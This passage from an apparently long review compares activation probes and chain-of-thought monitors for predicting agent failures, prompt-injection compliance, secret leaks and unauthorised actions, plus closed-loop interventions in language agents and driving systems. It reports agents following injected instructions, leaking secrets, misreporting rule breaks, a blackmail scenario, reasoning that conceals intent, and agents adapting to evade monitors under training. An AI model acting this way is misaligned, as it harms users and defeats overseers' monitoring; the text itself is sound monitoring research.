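| Chung and colleagues | Plans and activations, from different agents | No, only whether an event occurs within five steps | No, F1 score | No |
| Bush and colleagues | Activations | No, forecasts have no times | No, F1 score | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Activations | No, accuracy by number of steps ahead | No, AUROC | No |
| Advani and colleagues | Planned route and activations, from the same system | No, fixed three-second window | Partly, can be calculated when 20% of frames are flagged | No |
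| Huang and colleagues | Planned actions and activations, from the same policies | Partly, alarm time as a share of the episode | Partly, thresholds aim for a set rate but results are F1 scores | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated results of planned actions, compared with activations | No | Partly, balanced accuracy at the best threshold | No |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Planned actions and activations | Partly, alarm time relative to the last chance to recover | Yes | No |

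## Probes and written reasoning in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It reads a prompt containing its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then continues the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is a tool call, a command that another program carries out, such as sending an email or changing a password. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before each reply or tool call. An operator can therefore have a monitor read either the network's activations or its written reasoning before the agent acts. This choice is much like the one between activations and a planner's output.

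Studies of language-model agents often report false alarms at a fixed threshold. They measure lead time in sentences, tokens or calls instead of seconds, and they barely test adaptation.

### Written reasoning as a plan

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why a model's written reasoning can be informative. Reinforcement learning typically rewards only the final answer, so it shapes the reasoning indirectly, much as it shapes activations. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

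Hard tasks also force a model to write out some of its reasoning. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When a calculation needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. But these results may not include the incriminating part of the reasoning, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning.

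Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to rate the reasoning of five models on difficult questions the models had answered correctly. Average ratings were at least 97% of the maximum for whether a person could follow the text and at least 95% for whether it contained all the necessary steps. They note that on easy tasks the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation. A model that plans a safe response and then gives a harmful one would also need a separate test.

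A language-model agent's written reasoning differs from an explicit planner's plan in two ways. MuZero's plan and its action come from the same search, whereas a language model's reasoning is only further input to the network that writes the next tool call, and the call doesn't have to match it. The reasoning also doesn't have to simulate anything, since a model can write that a command is safe without predicting what the command will do.

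### How much the reasoning settles

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran agents from identical starting points to measure how far the text determines the action. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools. The tasks include prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow it.

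The researchers saved the state s in which the agent first read the injected instruction, then ran the rest of the episode several times. Let p(s) be the share of runs from that state that follow the instruction, and ȳ the share across all states. The part of the variation in outcomes that the state already settles is

V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

If the agent always follows the instruction from half of the states and never from the others, V is 1. If it follows the instruction 80% of the time from half of the states and 20% of the time from the others, V is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

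For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. A monitor that checks the agent only when it reads the injection can therefore account for at most 62% of the variation when the model reasons first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, V was only 0.52 even without reasoning.

Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning off partway and had the agent continue from there four times. On banking tasks, the share of the variation in outcomes that was already settled rose from 66% when Qwen3-8B read the injection to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. The reasoning therefore influences the action, but some of the variation was still unsettled when most of the reasoning had been written.

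An agent's written reasoning does not always reveal what the agent has decided to do. In one banking run, the injected instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through, the agent had written only about a missing bill and an unclear request from the user. It changed the password in that run and in all four continuations, but all six language models monitoring the reasoning gave it a risk score near zero.

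A different monitor caught this case. It sampled four continuations and had a second model judge whether their tool calls followed a planted instruction. Chung and colleagues similarly ran opaque Sokoban agents forward in a world model. With GPT-5 as the judge, the monitor's AUROC came within 0.04 of the estimated best score for any monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning so far. Each check requires several extra runs of the agent, and often a safe copy of the environment to run them in.

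### Whether activations give an earlier warning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, and tried to predict whether the models would refuse in their final response. Activations were clearly better predictors than the written reasoning, which could be misleading. In one example, a model noted that the request was illegal and then answered it anyway.

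The linear probe read the activations at the end of a reasoning sentence. The table shows F1 scores for predicting safe responses from one model, s1.1-7B, on three sets of requests.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning, without training | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for the task | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
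| Guessing at the known rate | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The probe also beat seven computer-science graduate students on a sample of 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. On two other models, the probe had the highest F1 score, but a text classifier did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, slightly on one model and clearly on the other.

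The probe gave some early warning. From the first 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, it predicted the response that came 50 sentences later with an F1 score of 0.5 to 0.6. With five sentences or fewer, the score for predictions that far ahead was 0.35 to 0.4. In a separate test, the score rose steadily from about 0.5 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.8 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

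The probe scores 0.5 before the model has written anything, which is far above chance, so much of the probe's performance may come from the request itself. A model refuses some requests almost every time, and a probe that detects those requests can score well without predicting anything about the current run.

Jia and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing only runs that began from the same state. In this comparison, a monitor that detects risky situations but uses no information about the particular run has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did no better than a word-frequency classifier. Differences in AUROC ranged from −0.07 to +0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero.

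The choice of text monitor mattered more. After 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o was at chance, while the estimated best possible score was 0.78. Stronger models came closer, but they needed 1,024 tokens of reasoning to reach an AUROC of about 0.81. The median length was 1,432 tokens, so in a typical run this warning would come about 400 tokens before the reasoning ended. Runs that followed the injection tended to reason for longer, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63. Measuring progress as a share of the final length therefore gives monitors information they would not have in operation, as with the clock in the robot tests.

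*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compared activations with text at several moments in the same episodes. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a company policy, which decides whether the agent has permission for a critical action. The study measured how well three monitors predicted unauthorised actions by four open models.

| Moment | Probe, AUROC | Trained text classifier, AUROC | Language model reading the record and reasoning, AUROC |
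|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| After the reasoning, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The probe had a small lead at the earliest moment, when every monitor was barely better than chance. Two actions before the violation, text was ahead by 0.05. Once warnings were accurate enough to use, the probe's main advantage was speed. It checked each action in under 0.1 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for the language model.

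Activations may be more useful when the agent has a reason to hide something. Fayyazi and colleagues told some agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, then predicted whether an agent that had broken the rules would misreport what it did. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81, the trained text classifier 0.78 and the language model that read the reasoning 0.65. This is a mild test of adaptation, because the agents followed an instruction about what to write and were not trained against the probe. Training against a monitor can change the written reasoning much more.

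### A warning at the last moment

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how short the warning can be before an agent under pressure breaks a rule. Raghav gave one agent a secret, such as a password-like token, and a rule never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in.

A linear probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written any of its next output. To stop the probe from scoring well by recognising a scenario or an early round, Raghav compared each call to the model only with other calls from the same scenario and round. With Qwen3-32B, on scenarios left out of training, the AUROC depended heavily on how far ahead the probe had to look:

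| Question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 |
| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 |

On new test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and raised false alarms on 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never leaked. A commercial text monitor with no training on the task caught 10 of them at a similar false-alarm rate. But a word-frequency classifier trained on the same calls as the probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with the probe's 0.98. Most of the probe's advantage over the commercial monitor therefore came from its training examples.

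The lead time is less than one call, but that can be enough if a program withholds the agent's output until the probe has scored the call. A person could not respond in time unless the program paused the agent.

Pausing the agent at every alarm would interrupt most episodes without a leak. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one in twenty leak-free episodes had a false alarm, caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Even this result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold chosen on the training episodes with the same target gave false alarms in 29% of the test episodes.

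For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe was applied to the private reasoning the model writes before each output. At a threshold fixed in advance, the probe caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and raised false alarms on 2.4% of calls in episodes without a leak.

### Finding misuse in long sessions

In a much larger study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe designed to run continuously in a commercial service. The probe monitors Beam, a language model made by Reflection AI, for users trying to carry out cyberattacks and for responses that help them. It scores every token and retains information about earlier ones, so each score can reflect the conversation so far.

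The researchers split long sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and a language model labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. Training on these labels helped the monitor find where harm occurred. In a matched comparison, a version trained only on whether a whole session contained harm was slightly better at ranking sessions (0.958 versus 0.947) but much worse at finding harmful requests within them (0.641 versus 0.900). These scores are a form of AUROC limited to false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 still means chance.

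The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would raise false alarms in at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On the test sessions, the monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and raised false alarms in 5.44% of harmless sessions. The language model Kimi K3, which read the text without special training, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks and raised false alarms in 5.85% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3 nearly matched the monitor when detection required only one flag at any point in a harmful session, detecting 92.6% of these sessions compared with the monitor's 94.1%.

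The false-alarm rate depended on what the harmless users were doing. In 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from a separate collection, it was only 0.56%. An operator whose customers mostly do legitimate security work can expect a higher rate than one whose customers build websites.

Alfano and colleagues also compared the first alarm in each harmful session with the first chunk labelled harmful.

| First alarm | Harmful sessions | Share |
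|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

These figures do not show how many alarms came in time. The first harmful chunk may be a user's request, in which case a later alarm could still come before the model helps. It may instead contain both the model's reasoning and the resulting tool call, so an alarm during that chunk could come before or after the harmful command.

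The early alarms are also hard to interpret. The monitor flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. On inspection, many of the flagged chunks seemed to be harmful but mislabelled, but others may have been false alarms that happened to come before real misuse.

In a further test, the researchers replayed attacks by an automated attacker that had bypassed Beam's existing safeguards. Without the monitor, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded and were still undetected when the response ended. The attacker received no feedback from the monitor, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would withstand attacks designed to evade it.

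### Forecasting an action or recognising a situation

An activation score that seems to predict a model's behavior may only describe what the model has just read. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three ways of reading a model's internal state, each on a different model, and none gave a reliable warning.

In a Qwen coding model, one direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original, with an AUROC of 1. When the same direction was used as an alarm, its score never crossed the threshold in 143 contexts taken just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases in which the model then continued an unsafe response.

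The researchers gave a Llama model the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on the activations at its last token. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe in one subject area and tested it in another, it gave no improvement in five of six pairings.

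The test on a Gemma model used directions that represent emotions, in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. The emotion scores made sense, but when two prompts began the same way, their scores were indistinguishable until the prompts diverged, as expected from Gao's argument about information. Adding an emotion direction to the activations could change the model's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific to emotion once the researchers also tried unrelated directions, such as ones for cats and weather.

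These negative results concern only three methods and do not rule out forecasting in general, but they show why a high AUROC needs controls. The table shows what several controls rule out and how probes performed under them.

| Control | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare runs from the same state | Recognising risky prompts | Jia and colleagues: early in the reasoning, probes did no better than word frequencies |
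| Compare calls from the same scenario and round | Recognising a scenario or an early round | Raghav: AUROC of 0.98 for the leaking call in test episodes |
| Compare an unauthorised action with the same action when authorised | Recognising the type of action | Fayyazi and colleagues: AUROC of 0.916 for the probe and 0.945 for trained text |
| Test in a new subject area | Learning details of one subject | Fomin and colleagues: no improvement in five of six pairings |

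Raghav's probe is the best evidence here that activations can reveal a particular action before the agent writes it. But the probe detects whether the agent is about to disclose a secret more than whether doing so is forbidden. When the agent had just read the secret, the alarm sounded for at least 97% of both permitted and forbidden disclosures. Otherwise, it sounded for 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. An operator whose agents often share such information legitimately would therefore see a much higher false-alarm rate than the 5.5% in the main test, where sharing was always forbidden.

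### When a good ranking makes a poor alarm

Gao tested whether probes with high AUROCs also work as alarms. In the AgentDojo part of this audit, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing an injected instruction, and the monitors predicted whether the agent would follow it. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. A case counted as a detection if any harmful attempt set off the alarm, and as a false alarm if any safe attempt did. Harmful attempts occurred in 38 cases and safe attempts in 75, with 31 cases having both.

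Gao set the thresholds on 100 other cases with safe attempts, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10% per case.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting, out of 38 | False alarms at 5% setting, out of 75 | Detected at 10% setting, out of 38 | False alarms at 10% setting, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and task information | 0.786 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 15 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
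| Text and last-token activations | 0.799 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 15 |
| Activations averaged over the prompt | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, the monitor with the highest AUROC detected none of the 38 harmful cases, and the other three detected one or two. With the limit set at 10%, they caught more than half, but their actual false-alarm rates were 18.7% to 20%.

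A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful attempts at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless attempts, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless attempts with the highest scores. Suppose 8% of harmless attempts score higher than every harmful one, and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 8% misses every harmful attempt.

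The results also depend on whether attempts or cases are scored. The AUROC of 0.922 is calculated over individual attempts, but false alarms accumulate over the attempts in a case, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

The excess false alarms at the 10% setting have a different cause. Based on the calibration cases, the last-token probe's false-alarm rate would be below 8.9%, with 95% confidence, if the test cases came from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases was about 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks, and their safe attempts evidently tended to score higher, although the agent and monitor were unchanged.

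The test had 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so Gao classed the evidence as insufficient. Detecting none of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%.

In another part of the audit, on agents that use business software through a web browser, the monitor's false-alarm rate of zero is meaningless because it never raised an alarm. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 harmless calibration cases, and certifying even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate takes 29.

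Activations did help in two other settings. One was detecting whether a prompt described a high-stakes situation, and the other was predicting whether a Llama model would refuse a request before it had written anything. The table compares detection rates for text alone and for text combined with activations. All false-alarm rates stayed within their limits, except when text alone was used to predict refusals at the 10% setting, where the rate was 11.8%.

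| Target | 5% setting: text | 5% setting: text and activations | 10% setting: text | 10% setting: text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompt | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Coming refusal | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

The gains at the 5% setting were clearly larger than chance would explain. The result for refusals is more convincing than the one for high-stakes prompts, because its text monitor included forecasts from a larger language model instead of using only word patterns. The gain also held for requests not in the training data, where detection at the 5% setting rose from 62% to 71%.

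The combined monitors still missed more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% setting, and neither target is a harmful action by an agent. In the two tests with tool-using agents, adding activations to the text monitor did not clearly improve it.

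## Experiments in which an alarm triggers a response

In most tests so far, the monitor's alarms triggered no response. Researchers can use such tests to count false alarms, but not to measure how much harm they would do if they triggered a response, which would change the rest of the episode. If a monitor flags step 5 of an episode that later succeeds, the recording shows that the alarm was false, but not whether the agent would still have succeeded if the alarm had made it undo that step and try again. The recording of a failed episode also cannot show whether responding to a correct alarm would have prevented the failure. To find out, researchers have to run the agent again with the response switched on.

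These experiments measure the harm false alarms do. They also test timing indirectly, since a response to an alarm that comes too late cannot prevent the failure. None of the agents below trained with its monitor in place, so the results provide no evidence on tamper-resistance.

### Responses that logs can evaluate

Recorded runs are enough to evaluate a response that only ends the episode. If a robot would otherwise keep trying until step 500 and fail, stopping and resetting it at step 200 saves 300 steps. A false alarm at step 200 of a run that would have succeeded wastes those 200 steps and the time for the reset. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use these numbers, which ordinary logs contain, to calculate a break-even false-alarm rate for stopping and resetting. For other responses, they restart failed runs from saved points in the simulation and measure how often each response leads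 to success.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) replayed logs to find out when it is worth abandoning a language-model agent's run to save tokens. Early stopping was worthwhile only when the monitor's AUROC, comparing runs of the same task, reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Monitors that read the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55.

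Published monitors often have AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate such scores, as in the robot tests. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task.

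### A critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, let a monitor interrupt language-model agents. The monitor, which they call a critic, is a small language model that reads the agent's steps and estimates the probability that the task will fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks left out of its training. The 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, so part of that score may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

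When the estimate exceeded 0.6, the critic triggered one of two responses. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place but prompted the agent to reconsider because the task might fail. The critic could interrupt each task up to three times. The researchers tested each response with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, giving four variants. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

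| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, range over four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
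| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant improved any agent. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 percentage points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, far more than chance would explain. The only clear gain was Qwen-3-8B's on ALFWorld, where it had almost no successes to lose. That gain was close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

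Interruptions harmed MiniMax-M2.1 much more than GLM-4.7, and the number of interruptions does not explain the difference. With the original probabilities, the critic made 2.8 interruptions per task for MiniMax-M2.1 and 2.5 for GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 lost at most 3 points on HotPotQA, while the share of HotPotQA tasks on which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated rollbacks used up its limited number of steps.

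In one HotPotQA run, Qwen-3-8B immediately identified the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted its first step, so the agent started searching, which led to further interruptions. It ran out of steps without submitting the answer.

Better predictions would have helped only a little. In a separate comparison with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success was 51% with the critic's rollbacks and 49% with equally frequent rollbacks at random steps. None of the six thresholds the researchers tried, from 0.4 to 0.9, brought success back to 57%. They estimated that if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent.

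The best time to intervene depended on the task. In every disrupted run on HotPotQA, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening that early. A longer lead time is therefore not always better. But on ALFWorld, allowing rollbacks only late in the run cut Qwen-3-8B's success rate to 4.3%, below its 5.8% without a critic.

### The break-even failure rate

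Whether an intervention helps depends on how many failures it rescues and how many successes it disrupts. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks, first without the critic and then with it. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that succeed with it, and d the share of the original successes that fail with it.

1. The critic rescues Npr tasks.
2. It disrupts N(1 − p)d tasks.
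3. The success rate therefore changes by pr − (1 − p)d.
4. This is positive when pr + pd > d, or p > d/(r + d).

Here, p replaces the probability of harm in the general cost rule for alarms, and the costs come from the agent's outcomes after real interventions. The calculation gives equal weight to a lost success and a rescued failure. If losing a success is k times as bad as rescuing a failure is good, the threshold becomes kd/(r + kd).

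In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 and failed on 42 without the critic (p = 42%). With the critic, it recovered 7 of the 42 failures (r = 17%) and lost 11 of the 58 successes (d = 19%). The break-even failure rate is 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or about 53%. The agent failed less often than that, so adding the critic reduced its successes from 58 to 54.

The formula is more useful for predicting what would happen at a different failure rate than for these 100 tasks, where it only shows that 7 is less than 11. If the agent failed on 60% of tasks and r and d stayed the same, the critic would raise success by about 2 points. But r and d can change a lot between tasks. For the same agent on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%.

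### A trial run before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before letting a critic intervene in normal operation. The operator runs the agent on these tasks with and without the critic, and deploys the critic only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, the agent failed on 89% of tasks. This was above the break-even rate, d/(r + d) = 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the test predicted a benefit. All four variants did better than the baseline on the full set of 202 tasks, but they gained less than the pilot implied. The agent failed on 94% of the full set, and at that rate the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. The actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

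The pilot had very few successes for the critic to disrupt. Its percentages fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), of which 16 succeeded without the critic and 9 of those 16 failed with it. Even if the runs were independent, the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. With r held at 12%, the break-even rate could then range from about 71% to 87%. A pilot needs many more than 50 tasks when either success or failure is rare.

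Chance also affects r and d. A language-model agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time even without an interruption, so some apparent rescues and disruptions would have occurred in any second run. On average these changes cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate both r and d, which distorts the break-even rate. The effect may be large here, since Vasudev and colleagues estimate that picking the better of two complete runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA by 11 points. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how many outcomes change by chance.

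### A robot that recovered

An intervention can work well when the monitor rarely interrupts successful runs and the robot can recover reliably. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a predefined recovery routine.

| Task | Trials | Failures | Detected | Recovered | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a toolbox, simulated | 40 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 39 |
| Packing reels, real robot | 40 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 35 |

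If every failure would otherwise have ended its trial, the real robot would have completed only 22 of the 40 trials without the monitor. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries, so d was zero in these trials and any rescue was a net gain. However, at least 22 of the real trials contained no failure, and zero false alarms in 22 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% per trial. The trials also do not show how much an unnecessary recovery would disrupt the robot.

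### Taking over from a driving system

Driving simulators allow researchers to test responses that would be dangerous to test on a road. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that checks a car's planned route and takes control if the route looks unsafe. They tested it with three neural networks that turn camera images into planned routes: VAD (the system in the earlier open-loop test), TCP and UniAD. These tests were closed-loop, so the car's movements changed what it and other road users encountered next.

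Argus works as follows:

1. It uses a simple physical model to predict where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds, given the planned route. It enlarges their outlines to allow for errors.
2. It marks a frame as hazardous if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision is no further away than in the previous frame. It also checks for ignored stop signals and for a car that has stalled.
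3. In the standard setting, four hazardous frames out of the last five trigger a takeover for collisions and stop signals.
4. A separate controller then steers around obstacles and adjusts the speed. It returns control after 20 consecutive safe frames.

The table shows the results on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time without a violation.

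| Driving system | Success alone | Success with Argus | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.23 | 4.31 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.66 | 4.90 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.67 | 5.16 |

Argus roughly halved collisions and more than doubled the success rate, though the cars still crashed four to five times per kilometre on these deliberately hazardous routes. The paper's main figure, a 150% average improvement in driving score, makes the results look better. It is the average of a 54% improvement on these routes and a 247% improvement on 20 much longer ones, where scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100 and no car completed a route.

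The delay Argus adds depends on whether one counts computing time or waiting time. The replacement controller takes about 12 milliseconds per frame. The monitor takes about 365 milliseconds, but it runs in parallel with the driving system, UniAD, which takes about 535 milliseconds per frame anyway. But a takeover requires four hazardous frames. At UniAD's speed, Argus would trigger a takeover about 2 seconds after the first of them, and the forecast covers only 3 seconds. Frames in the simulator are 0.05 seconds apart, so if the simulator paused while the software was computing, as is common, the results leave out most of this delay.

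### The cost of needless takeovers

Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes at most 3 seconds before a violation. By this measure, Argus caught 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary. A successful takeover prevents the violation that would have shown it was necessary, so applying the definition requires knowing what would have happened without the takeover. The definition also treats a takeover 3 seconds before a violation the same as one a moment before it.

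A smaller test with UniAD on ten routes gives some idea of the downsides of needless takeovers. The researchers varied the number of hazardous frames needed to trigger a takeover.

| Hazardous frames needed | Share of takeovers that were necessary | Share of violations caught | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
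| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The first four settings caught every violation, so the drop in success from 60% to 30% is probably due to unnecessary takeovers. Making the predicted outlines much larger had a similar effect. Argus still caught every violation, but only 43% of its takeovers were necessary and success fell to 20%, the same as with settings that missed a third or half of the violations. However, the tests used ten routes, so a 10-point difference is one route. The settings also change how early Argus takes over, which may affect success too.

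### Braking on internal activations

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, called RiskMonitor in later versions of the paper, that estimates the risk of a collision from the internal activations of a driving system, UniAD. It builds on loss prediction, in which a small network learns to estimate how large another network's error will be. The monitor reads UniAD's planning tokens, the vectors from which UniAD produces its planned route. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the car brakes.

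The researchers tested it in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds a vehicle on a collision course.

| What triggers the brakes | Scenarios that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 63.9% |
| A rule applied to the planner's outputs | 33.3% |
| RiskMonitor, planning tokens only | 26.5% |
| RiskMonitor, planning tokens and the geometry decoded from them | 23.7% |

This experiment is one of the few that compare internal activations with planner outputs when the alarm triggers a response. The activations did better here, whereas in the open-loop test of VAD, adding them to the planned route gave no clear improvement. But the VAD test used the same type of trained network for both sets of inputs, while this experiment compared a network trained on activations with a rule applied to the planner's outputs. A network trained on the planner's outputs might have done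 as well as RiskMonitor.

The collision rates also don't measure the harm caused by false alarms. Every scenario contains a real threat, so braking is almost always the right response, and a monitor that braked constantly could score very well. Xiong and colleagues therefore measure false alarms separately, as the number per minute of recorded driving. This shows how often the car would brake unnecessarily, but a recording cannot show whether the car behind would have hit it.

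Both driving studies include UniAD. Argus reduced UniAD's collisions per kilometre by 54%, and RiskMonitor reduced the share of scenarios in which UniAD collided by 59% to 63%. These figures do not show which monitor gives better warnings, because the driving tasks differed. Argus was tested on whole routes through synthetic towns, including stop signals and blocked lanes, while RiskMonitor was tested on short scenarios built around a single threat.

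The responses differ even more. Argus can steer around an obstacle and then return control, while RiskMonitor only brakes. To measure the effect of the response, Wang and colleagues kept Argus's monitor the same and simplified the controller that takes over. On ten routes with VAD, a basic car-following controller had a 20% success rate and 8.2 collisions per kilometre, while the full controller had a 60% success rate and no collisions.

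## Experiments that train an agent under its monitor

When a monitor's alarms lower the reward during training instead of interrupting a run, an agent can increase its reward either by stopping the misconduct or by changing so that the monitor no longer detects it. Experiments that train agents this way provide the most direct evidence of how agents adapt to monitors. Nearly all use language models. Some report false-alarm rates, but none measures lead time.

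### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, the agent's reward is

R = R_task − αs,

where R_task is the reward for the task, s is the monitor's score (or 1 for an alarm and 0 for none) and α sets the size of the penalty. Many researchers also subtract β × KL(π′‖π), which discourages the trained policy π′ from moving far from the original policy π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time measuring how much the two policies' outputs differ.

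After training, the researchers check the agent's behavior with a test independent of the monitor, such as running the agent's code on hidden test cases. Without this check, a drop in alarms is ambiguous. Suppose 40% of responses are harmful before training and the monitor detects 90% of them, so it correctly flags 36% of all responses. If it correctly flags only 2% after training, the agent may have almost stopped misbehaving. Or the agent may misbehave as often as before, while the monitor detects only 5% of the harmful responses.

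A training test should therefore report:

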